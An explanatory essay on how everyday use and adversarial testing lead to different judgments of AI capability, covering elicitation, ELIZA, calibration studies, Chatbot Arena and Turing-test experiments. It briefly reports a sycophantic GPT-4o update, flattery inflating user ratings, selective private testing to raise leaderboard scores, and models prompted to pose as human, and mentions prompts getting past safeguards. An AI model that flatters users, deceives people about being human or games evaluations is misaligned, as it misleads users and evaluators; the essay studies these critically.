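# Judging what AI systems can do: everyday use compared with adversarial testing

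## Capability judgments and the two ways of forming them

A capability judgment is a belief about what an AI system can do. People form these judgments in two main ways. Most use a system for their own purposes and notice how well it works. A smaller number question it rigorously to bring out something that ordinary use would not show. People using the two methods often reach different judgments about the same system, which can happen even when everyone is careful and honest.

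Suppose a property manager looks after a few hundred commercial leases. Most contain a break clause, which lets the tenant leave early by giving notice before a certain date. For a year she has pasted leases into a chatbot and asked it for that date. The answer is usually right, and when it looks odd, she rewords her question and generally gets a better one. Her firm's compliance officer, who distrusts the chatbot, spends an afternoon testing it. He picks leases in which a schedule at the back changes the notice period, a side letter changes it again, and the notice is counted in working days in a month with two public holidays. Most of the dates come back wrong. Both have observed accurately, but she tells her colleagues that the chatbot can read a lease, and he tells them that it can't.

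The chatbot runs on a large language model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do things with language, such as writing, translating or summarising it. Training adjusted a vast set of numbers inside the program until its output fitted the patterns in the text, so nobody had to write rules about leases into it. A prompt is everything that goes into the model, including the question, the pasted lease and any standing instructions the chatbot's maker has placed before the conversation. The maker also adds an interface, filters and perhaps a web search, so the same model can do better in one product than in another. Replies also depend partly on chance, and the same prompt may produce a different one each time. To compare systems under fixed conditions, researchers use benchmarks, which are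 set lists of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the system got right. The manager and the compliance officer each drew a conclusion from some cases chosen in a particular way, and neither ran a benchmark.

### Capability and performance

A system's performance is what it did on a given occasion, while its capability is what it can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, time and number of attempts. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from the speaker's actual speech, which tiredness can affect. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies the distinction to machines, whose strange failures may reflect a deep difference from human minds or only a superficial one.

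*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who takes a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can believe untrue things. She may fail because the question's wording confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns the higher probability to the correct ending of the story. So a single success or failure does not prove whether a capacity is present.

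Designers of school exams have long had names for two ways an answer can misrepresent a test-taker's skills. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025), who want AI evaluation to borrow more from exam design, describe a family of models that includes both. The "slip" probability is the chance that a test-taker with all the needed skills answers wrongly, and the "guess" probability is the chance that one without them answers rightly. Suppose that nearly every lease in a manager's files requires six months' notice. A chatbot that always counted back six months would seem to read leases carefully until it was given one that required nine.

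There is some disagreement about what lies behind performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that cognitive scientists often define competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across many tasks, and having more of it always helps. The definition by stated conditions is more modest because it leaves open what is inside the machine. It is enough for judging whether someone's impression is accurate, because the impression can only be checked against behaviour under known conditions.

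The question "Can the chatbot find a break date?" has no answer until the conditions are specified. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an evaluator has to specify, including the version of the system, the means of access, the settings, the tools, the computing budget, the prompts and the criteria for a good answer. Most of these matter even for a lease. A user may ask for the date outright, or may first ask for a list of every passage that mentions notice and then for the date. The chatbot may or may not have a calendar for counting working days. The criteria also vary, since a manager who wants a diary reminder needs only the right month, while a solicitor serving the notice needs the right day.

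The number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. Say that the chatbot finds the date 80 per cent of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If somebody in the office can recognise the right date on sight, the chatbot can very nearly always do the job; if every reply goes straight to a tenant, a run of five will usually contain a mistake. (Real attempts are seldom independent. If the same confusing schedule causes the error each time, asking again gains little.)

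Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to obtain a system's best performance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, doing it well helps evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a casual tester sees and what a skilled, well-equipped one sees.

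### Three quantities, and the error of an impression

Even when the conditions are settled, the colleagues who hear both verdicts may want to know different things. One is the typical rate, which is how often the chatbot succeeds on the leases that actually arrive, with the kind of prompts the manager writes. Another is the hard-input rate, which is how badly it does on the hardest inputs that still belong to the task. The last is its ceiling, which is the most it can do with skilled help.

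The three measures are useful for different decisions. The manager can use the typical rate to decide how much checking to budget for. The hard-input rate matters to anyone whose opponent chooses the inputs, or for whom a rare mistake would be ruinous. The ceiling matters for judging what the system makes possible at all, whether for a well-organised firm or for a criminal. All three are equally valid descriptions of the system's capability.

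The error of an impression is the believed value minus the actual value of one specified quantity. A positive error is an overestimate, and a negative error is an underestimate. The claim that people overestimate AI is neither true nor false until someone specifies the quantity.

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose the typical rate is 80 per cent, the hard-input rate is 30 per cent and the ceiling is 97 per cent. The chatbot reaches that ceiling on the same ordinary leases when an expert writes the prompts, supplies a calendar tool and has the system check each date against the text. The manager believes that it gets 90 per cent of dates right, because she counts those it got right only after she reworded her question. The compliance officer believes that it gets 40 per cent right, after making some allowance for how hard his leases were. The errors are in percentage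 points.

| Quantity | True value | Manager's error (believes 90%) | Officer's error (believes 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rate | 80% | +10 | −40 |
| Hard-input rate | 30% | +60 | +10 |
| Ceiling | 97% | −7 | −57 |

The manager's belief is far too high compared with the hard-input rate and somewhat too low compared with the ceiling. Even the sceptical officer's belief is too high for the first and too low for the second, though by different amounts. The two err in opposite directions only when compared with the typical rate, where the officer is further off, though with other figures the manager could be. A ceiling is not always a percentage. The ceiling of interest is often the hardest task a system can complete at all, and belief and truth must then be compared in another unit, such as the time the task would take a skilled person.

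The typical rate and the hard-input rate can both follow from one underlying level of ability. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many adaptive school tests, expresses this in a formula. In its simplest form the probability of a correct answer is

Pr(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A chatbot with θ = 2 succeeds on about 80 per cent of leases with b = 0.6 and about 30 per cent of leases with b = 2.85. If the manager and the officer knew how difficult their leases were, they could work back to the same θ and resolve their disagreement. In practice they do not know, because what is difficult for a lawyer may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a language model.

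Jo and Wilson see a further obstacle. Theories of this kind treat whatever ability and difficulty leave unexplained as random noise, which averages out over enough questions. With AI systems, they argue, much of it is systematic, and they write the score on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

The system's underlying level on that question is θᵢ. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the question's phrasing, r(h) the shift due to settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice, and g(c) the shift due to context, including the maker's standing instructions. Only εᵢ is noise, so averaging over many questions removes it but leaves the other terms. This seems to describe the two people in the property firm fairly well. Over a year the manager has settled on wordings that work, so s is above zero in nearly everything she sees, while the officer kept the wordings that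 caused trouble. Another year of her use or another afternoon of his testing would make each of them more confident without bringing their judgments closer together.

### The two kinds of adversarial testing

The manager's use of the chatbot is cooperative use, since she wants the exchange to succeed and is not testing anything. The officer spent the afternoon on adversarial testing, which is questioning designed to expose what ordinary use would not show. Ordinary use can hide abilities as well as weaknesses, and methods for finding hidden abilities push the estimate of what the system can do up, while methods for finding hidden weaknesses push it down.

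Someone who searches for failures varies the inputs until the system goes wrong. In red-teaming, the organised form of this, a dedicated group looks for weaknesses or openings for misuse before others find them. Searching for failures tends to lower estimates of what a system can do, partly because it reveals real faults and partly because the cases people see are selected for failure. If an officer tries two hundred leases and circulates the ten worst replies, his colleagues learn something about how often the system fails on hard inputs but almost nothing about how often it fails on typical ones.

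Someone who searches for ability keeps the task fixed and varies the help. The tester rewrites the prompt, adds tools, allows more time and more attempts, and stops when the system succeeds or the budget runs out. This tends to raise the estimate of what the system can do. Selection also affects the estimate, since one success in fifty attempts makes a good demonstration. If an expert had the chatbot list every amendment to the officer's leases in order before it counted any days, it might get right some of the dates that he recorded as failures.

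Google DeepMind uses dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help to cause severe harm, and red-teaming to find out whether the safeguards around such a model hold (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). It gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can. If a cleverly worded prompt gets past the safeguards and obtains instructions for a weapon, testers should lower their estimate of the system's robustness and raise their estimate of what it can do.

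Neither search is likely to reach the true extreme. The worst inputs a tester has found are probably not the worst that exist, so even a hostile tester may overestimate the hard-input rate. Similarly, the best result so far is normally a lower bound on the ceiling, provided it did not come from luck or a memorised answer. This makes inability hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluators can rarely prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, because performance depends so heavily on the particular examples and prompt. A long run of failures shows only that the prompts and tools tried were not enough.

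### Humanlikeness, trust and attitudes

Surveys and headlines often merge capability with other beliefs and feelings about AI, such as how humanlike it seems. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but not humanlike, while a chatbot can discuss a lease fluently and get the date wrong. The imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by text alone, primarily tests humanlikeness. People easily confuse humanlikeness with capability because they so readily see human traits in a machine's output, a habit that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as deeply ingrained even among researchers.

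Trustworthiness is closer to capability but still distinct from it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from raw capability and breaks it into parts. Two of these, whether a system behaves the same way when a task is repeated and whether it copes when conditions change, overlap with the quantities above. Another is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, which a success rate doesn't show. A chatbot that finds 80 per cent of dates and flags the doubtful ones is more useful to the firm than one that finds 85 per cent and presents them all with equal confidence. Trust also depends on what a system tends to do, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* observes that such tendencies, unlike capabilities, can be harmful when there is too much of them as well as too little. For example, a chatbot with too little caution invents a date for a lease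 that has no break clause, while one with too much sends every question back to a solicitor.

General attitudes to AI are even further removed from judgments of capability. One person may fear AI because she thinks it is very capable, while another may favour it but think it can do little more than tidy up emails. A poll about whether people are worried about AI or trust AI companies therefore doesn't measure how capable they think the systems are. The compliance officer may want the chatbot banned, and may be right about the risk to the firm, yet still underestimate how often it finds the date by forty percentage points.

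## Why friendly conversation makes a system look more capable

The property manager's good results were partly her own work. She chose the leases, wrote the prompts and decided which replies to count as successes. None of this was dishonest, and she would have done the same for a new assistant.

The user helps the chatbot partly by choosing its tasks. She first tried it on standard leases because most of hers are standard. After two bad results with leases amended by a side letter, she went back to reading those herself, so the chatbot's record has improved since then even though the system is no better. She also cuts out the floor plans and insurance schedule before pasting in a lease, and mentions that her client is the landlord. If the reply still looks odd, she rewords the question.

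She also judges the chatbot's replies generously. Sometimes it replies that the tenant should give notice about six months before the break date, subject to the terms of the lease. She knows that the break date is 24 June, so she takes this to mean 24 December and puts that in her diary, though the chatbot never worked out a date. When a reply confidently gives a plausible date, she seldom checks the lease.

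Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a date in each of 100 leases. It gets 80 right at the first attempt and ten more after she rewords the question. If she also accepts five of the remaining wrong dates because they look plausible, she will remember 95 successes, although ten needed her help and five were mistakes. Choosing easy leases, supplying context and rewording the question help the chatbot get more dates right, whereas reading its answers generously and leaving them unchecked only make it look more accurate.

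### What a listener adds

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why listeners are generous. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, each contributing what their shared purpose calls for at that point. He spelled this out in four maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
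- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Listeners rely on the maxims even when a speaker appears to break one. Suppose the manager asks a solicitor whether a tenant's notice is valid, and he answers that it is very nicely typed. She assumes he is still cooperating, looks for a reason he would answer that way, and concludes that the notice is worthless. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. Her reasoning works because the solicitor did mean something. If a program prints an irrelevant sentence, a listener can reason the same way and arrive at a meaning that nothing in the program corresponds to.

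People bring these expectations to machines. Panfili et al. (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, asked 23 people to use Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and then rate and discuss the experience. The participants applied Grice's maxims to Alexa, sometimes explicitly.

Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, studied how breaking the maxims affects a program's success in imitating human language. They used transcripts of the Loebner Prize contest, an annual competition in which programs took Turing tests, and concluded that modeling cooperation would be the greatest challenge for builders of such programs. Saygın's master's thesis, *Turing Test and Conversation* (1999), describes an earlier survey on the same question, which shows how readers respond to a speaker who breaks the maxims. She gave 87 adults 14 excerpts from the contest. One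 group of 44 first marked which maxims each speaker had broken, without knowing that one speaker in every excerpt was a program. They then learned this and judged how human-like the program's lines were. The other 43 did the two tasks in the opposite order, so they knew about the programs from the start.

| What the program did | Maxim that readers saw it break (first group / second group) | Readers who found it human-like (first group / second group) |
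|---|---|---|
| Swore, denied a theft and asked whether its partner thought it was a liar too | Manner: 81% / 83% | 98% / 78% |
| Replied to someone from Perth with a list of Western Australia's borders | Quantity: 93% / 93% | 10% / 15% |
| Answered a question about its typing speed with a remark on how fast men and women run | Relation: 90% / 86% | 5% / 12% |

In comments beside the excerpts, people in the first group put the strange replies down to drugs, confusion or mental illness, and three of them independently decided that one program was a child. Saygın believes that the possibility of a computer did not occur to them. They kept assuming that a person was speaking and changed their idea of who it was. Readers who know that a machine may be present have an easier explanation for odd replies, and she argues that they blame the machine instead of continuing to look for an implied meaning.

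The survey does not show that charitable reading raises every score. The first group rated the swearing program higher than the second group did but rated the other two lower, perhaps because people who had struggled to make sense of a conversation felt cheated when they learned why. The survey also measured humanlikeness, and bad temper made a program seem more human. It used excerpts chosen because they contained violations, and only about a tenth of its readers were native speakers of English.

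Her results are least informative about the maxim of quality, which matters most for chatbots today. The false statements in her excerpts were usually also irrelevant or badly put, so she could not isolate the effect of falsehood. But she doubted that any judge would take a false statement alone as a sign of a machine. A wrong break date in a clear, relevant sentence of the right length violates only the maxim of quality, and the manager can detect the error only by checking the lease.

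### What ELIZA did and what its users supplied

The listener's contribution to a conversation is easiest to see when the program does very little. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that conversed through a typewriter. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule attached to that word. The rule cut the sentence into pieces and put some of them into a stock phrase. He compared this to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in a sentence about being unhappy, and who can ask how long the speaker has been unhappy without knowing what the word means. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark that would fit almost anything, or sometimes reworked something the user had typed earlier.

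The keywords and rules formed a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks her to talk about boats, she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

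This invented exchange follows the published script. A woman types, "My sister and I are always quarrelling." The program finds several keywords and keeps "my", the highest-ranked. "Sister" is on the script's list of family words, so the program prints "Tell me more about your family." It also swaps the pronouns in her sentence, adds a stock opening, and stores the result. The woman herself adds the idea that her listener wants to know why the sisters quarrel.

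Next she types, "She always has to be right." The only keyword is "always", and the program prints a request for a specific example. It might have printed the same request if she had written that it always rains on Sundays. To her, the listener seems to have caught her exaggerating.

Then she writes, "Last week she sold the piano," which contains no keyword. If a counter inside the program happens to be in the right state, the program prints a question it stored earlier, about whether that has anything to do with the fact that she and her sister are always quarrelling. The program used nothing from her sentence about the piano. She connects the piano with the quarrel herself, but the program seems to have done so, which makes this look like its cleverest reply so far.

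She answers, "I am unhappy about it." The program turns "I am" into "you are", finds "unhappy" on a list of four gloomy adjectives, and prints that it is sorry to hear she is unhappy. She reads the sympathy into this reply. If she had asked which instrument her sister sold, the program would have printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", because it kept no record of the piano. One such question undoes the effect of the previous four replies, but a person who wants to talk about her sister has no reason to ask it.

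Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, made the same point about a conversation he had published. He wrote that, except in the last reply, any continuity readers saw was an illusion, because each reply responded only to the line just before it. He told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the role. When they did, the replies got worse remarkably quickly. He also noticed that a puzzling reply could improve a user's opinion of the program, because she would assume the program had a deeper reason for it. But if she had to make too many excuses for the program, or her excuses contradicted each other, the whole impression could collapse.

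Weizenbaum's best-known observation concerns his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew what it was. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. The evidence is weak, because anyone typing something personal might not want her employer to read it. His daughter Miriam Weizenbaum later objected that he had treated a human need as a sign of stupidity. But he saw the same reaction in other people. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, lists three things that shocked him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

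The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, reported in *The Second Self* (1984) that some ELIZA users tried to trick the program and expose it, but many more protected the illusion that it understood them by avoiding questions they knew would confuse it. The manager does much the same, less deliberately, when she doesn't show the system her awkward leases.

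ELIZA kept a conversation going by hiding its failures to understand. Weizenbaum argued that a useful program would have to reveal them, and he built a second version to do so. When asked for the area of a ball, it checked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere before calculating the area.

### Confidence in answers that may be wrong

ELIZA gave no answers that anyone could mark right or wrong, so Weizenbaum could not measure how far his users were mistaken. Modern chatbots do give such answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered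 by a small version of GPT-4o.

The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Users of a chatbot do not normally see this number. One measure was the expected calibration error, which sorts the estimates into bands and asks how far confidence differs from accuracy in each:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|.

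Here Bₘ is the set of estimates in band *m*, N is the total number of estimates, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the share of correct answers in the band. If people give each answer in a band a 90 per cent chance of being right and 60 per cent of them are right, the band has an error of 30 points. When people were given the models' ordinary explanations, their error was much larger than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from overconfidence.

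People were also poor at telling which answers to trust. The second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who had read the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them roughly evenly over the models' levels of confidence, which gave doubtful answers more weight than they have in the full question sets, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who knew from daily use that chatbots usually answer correctly would have guessed too high. It is harder to explain in this way why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, since a person whose estimates are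 all twenty points too high can still rank right answers above wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanations and whether they described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The barest had about nine, just enough to state the answer and the degree of certainty. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, which means that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Each question appeared in every style to different people, so the effect on trust cannot come from long explanations accompanying better answers. The extra words did not help people spot mistakes. AUC was 0.54 for long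 explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be chance.

Expressions of doubt strongly reduced people's confidence in the answers. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were therefore overconfident because they took fluent explanations as a sign of knowledge, and the models wrote fluent explanations whether or not they had the knowledge. All three models are now old, and later ones answer far more of these questions correctly. This changes how often confidence is misplaced, but it gives no reason to think that readers have become better at noticing when it is.

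### Votes, style and flattery

Impressions like these also feed into a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a user types a prompt and receives replies from two models whose names the site hides. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the user then picks the more helpful reply, and how the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The arithmetic resembles the test formula for leases. If β is a model's strength, then

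Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

On the site's published scale, a lead of 100 points means voters are expected to prefer the stronger model about 64 per cent of the time. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from influencing the vote, and users' own prompts are more varied than any fixed benchmark. But a vote records which reply the voter preferred. Voters usually have not checked either reply, and may have asked the question because they did not know the answer.

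The site's operators knew that appearance affects votes, and in 2024 they introduced a correction for style. It adds a term to the formula:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · (z_A − z_B)).

The z terms record each reply's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give to these features. Length mattered far more than the rest. The corrected ranking uses β alone, which lowered the rank of small models that wrote long, heavily formatted replies, such as GPT-4o mini, and raised that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some replies are long because they contain more useful material, and the correction may penalise them for it. It also can't remove the effect of features that weren't counted, such as charm.

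Flattery is a good example because it leaves a reply's layout unchanged. In experiments reported in 2025 by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot rated flattering replies as higher in quality and put more trust in the model that wrote them. In April of that year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The small number of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Neither case involved marking answers right or wrong, so they show that flattery improves a model's perceived quality, but they don't measure how much it distorts beliefs about accuracy. Still, a user who thinks a reply is good will often conclude that the system is good at the task.

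Model makers can take advantage of this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several will be too high on average. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered model variants on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by testing identical or nearly identical versions.

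The operators replied that private testing was an announced policy, and that one company's decision to submit more versions did not mean the site had treated another unfairly. How serious the problem is depends on why the winning version won. If the versions are identical, its lead is luck and should shrink as new votes come in after release. If they differ in tone, the company has found the tone voters like best, and the lead will last. The lead then accurately measures what voters prefer but is misleading about what the model can do. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* makes the related criticism that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

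### When help from the user should count

A serious objection to treating all this as error is that people understand one another only because they interpret each other charitably. Nobody says that a colleague's competence is an illusion because he needs a clear question. Weizenbaum himself accepted much of this. He argued that no person ever understands another completely, because no two lives are alike. People understand each other within tolerances that depend on the purpose, and he thought the same standard should apply to machines. By that standard, a chatbot that gives a cooperative manager the dates she needs has a real and useful ability.

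We can test the objection by asking what the system contributes when the user knows nothing. ELIZA contributes nothing about pianos or sisters that the woman did not type herself. The models that Steyvers and colleagues studied contribute much more. Their participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, but when shown GPT-3.5's answers they got 51 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. Untrained online workers in earlier research got about 35 per cent right on similar questions, though the comparison is rough because the questions were not the same. The knowledge came from the model's answers, and the participants added little of their own. They went along with the model in 82 per cent of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, on questions where the model had been right 39 per cent of the time. They could hardly tell its good answers from its bad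 ones.

Conversation between people also has a safeguard that ELIZA lacked. A speaker who sees that a listener has misunderstood can say so, and a listener who is lost can ask. Charitable interpretation is fairly safe when either side can correct it. A chatbot would provide some of the same protection if it asked the manager whether a side letter had changed the notice period, but if it fills the gap with a likely answer, she has to do all the checking herself.

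The objection therefore holds for help that improves the chatbot's work, as long as people mention that help when they describe the ability. The chatbot does find 90 per cent of break dates for a manager who knows leases and rewords her questions. That figure would be a poor guide if the firm let tenants question the chatbot directly, because a tenant may not notice that a date looks odd. But describing these conditions does not correct the five wrong dates that the manager accepted without checking. She may discover one of them only when a tenant gives notice that is valid under the lease but too late according to the date in her diary.

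## What interrogators do in imitation games, and what it reveals

In an imitation game, an interrogator, or judge, exchanges typed messages with hidden witnesses and tries to work out which of them is a machine. She has no reason to choose easy questions or excuse odd answers, so if friendly use makes a system look better than it is, the game should correct that impression. Whether it does depends on what interrogators ask, and most of them make small talk.

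### Turing's game and Dennett's quick probe

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the game in 1950 as a replacement for the question whether machines can think. In his version, a man and a woman sat out of sight and typed answers to an interrogator, who had to decide which of them was the woman. The man tried to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tried to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before. In the version most researchers run now, one witness is a human, the other is a machine, and both try to pass as human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and random guessing would produce a rate of about 50 per cent.

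Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this figure is not part of the test itself. The difference matters because a program needs a win rate of only 30 per cent to meet the forecast. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, and the organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped it by giving the judges a reason to excuse its clumsy English and ignorance. It had met the forecast, but its win rate was still well below 50 per cent.

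Turing imagined harder questions than the ones Goostman faced. His interrogator asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds before giving a sum that is off by a hundred. Turing expected perfect arithmetic to expose a machine, so a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes to win.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the game as a test of ability. In a 1985 essay he argued for what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He thought a few questions were enough because an ordinary question can draw on so much knowledge. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Here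 "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. To get both right, a reader has to know something about committees, parades and what each side is likely to want, and no list of prepared answers could cover every question of this kind.

Dennett's claim depends on the interrogator being free to ask anything and using that freedom. He thought the unrestricted test was more than strong enough if judges used it well, and he dismissed versions that limited them to one topic. An experimenter can easily meet the first condition by setting a rule, but the second depends on the players.

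### One witness or two

Many experiments use a two-party game because it is easier to organise. The interrogator talks to a single witness, who may be a person or a machine, and says which she thinks it is. The results look similar to those of Turing's game but should be interpreted differently.

One way to see why is to suppose that every witness leaves an impression of humanness, which varies from game to game. Call it *X*_M for the machine and *X*_H for the human. In the three-party game the interrogator picks whichever witness made the stronger impression, so

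win rate = Pr(*X*_M > *X*_H).

In the two-party game she has nobody to compare the witness with. She says "human" if the impression exceeds some private threshold *c*, so

pass rate = Pr(*X*_M > *c*).

A lenient interrogator passes nearly everyone as human, so a machine's pass rate means little unless the study also reports how often the same interrogators passed real people.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, did report it. They ran a public two-party game online with a five-minute limit and analysed 4,730 games. OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed in 49.7 per cent of its games, which sounds like a coin toss. But human witnesses passed in 66 per cent. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the two pass rates can be converted into a three-party win rate:

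win rate = Φ((z_M − z_H) / √2).

Here z_M and z_H are the two pass rates expressed as distances along a standard bell curve, and Φ turns a distance back into a probability. GPT-4's figures convert to a win rate of about 38 per cent. In a later two-party experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4o passed 77 per cent of the time and humans 71 per cent, which converts to a win rate of about 55 per cent. The conversion is rough, because seeing two witnesses side by side may also help an interrogator notice things she would otherwise miss.

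The largest two-party game, "Human or Not?", gave players hardly any time to probe. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it had been. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. Jones and Bergen note that each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, which ruled out complicated questions. Players also had no separate roles, so everyone spent some of the two minutes proving that they were human. The game included no simple chatbot for comparison, so a careless guess and a hard decision look the same in the data.

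### A three-party game with 1,023 rounds

Jones and Bergen then moved to Turing's three-party game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the following year. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question both witnesses in side-by-side chat windows. The median conversation contained eight messages, so a typical interrogator read about four replies from each witness before deciding.

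The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Weizenbaum's ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were each tested with two prompts. The short prompt contained the rules, some recent news, and a statement that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

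| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators choosing between a person and GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the machine as the human nearly three times out of four. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its 56 per cent win rate is consistent with guessing, but it may also be consistent with interrogators having a modest ability to tell. Among the undergraduates, Llama won 49 of 108 games, or 45 per cent, with a margin of error from about 36 to 55 per cent. ELIZA is a useful control because it would also have won about half its games if players had been clicking at random.

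The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points. Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts with seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, so the 73 per cent reflects a search for the model's best performance. Luck in the earlier round can't explain that figure, because they measured it in new games. They argue that the persona doesn't invalidate the result, since every program needs some instructions and a developer could train the model to behave the same way. Anyone who accepts that capability depends on stated conditions would find this argument hard to reject.

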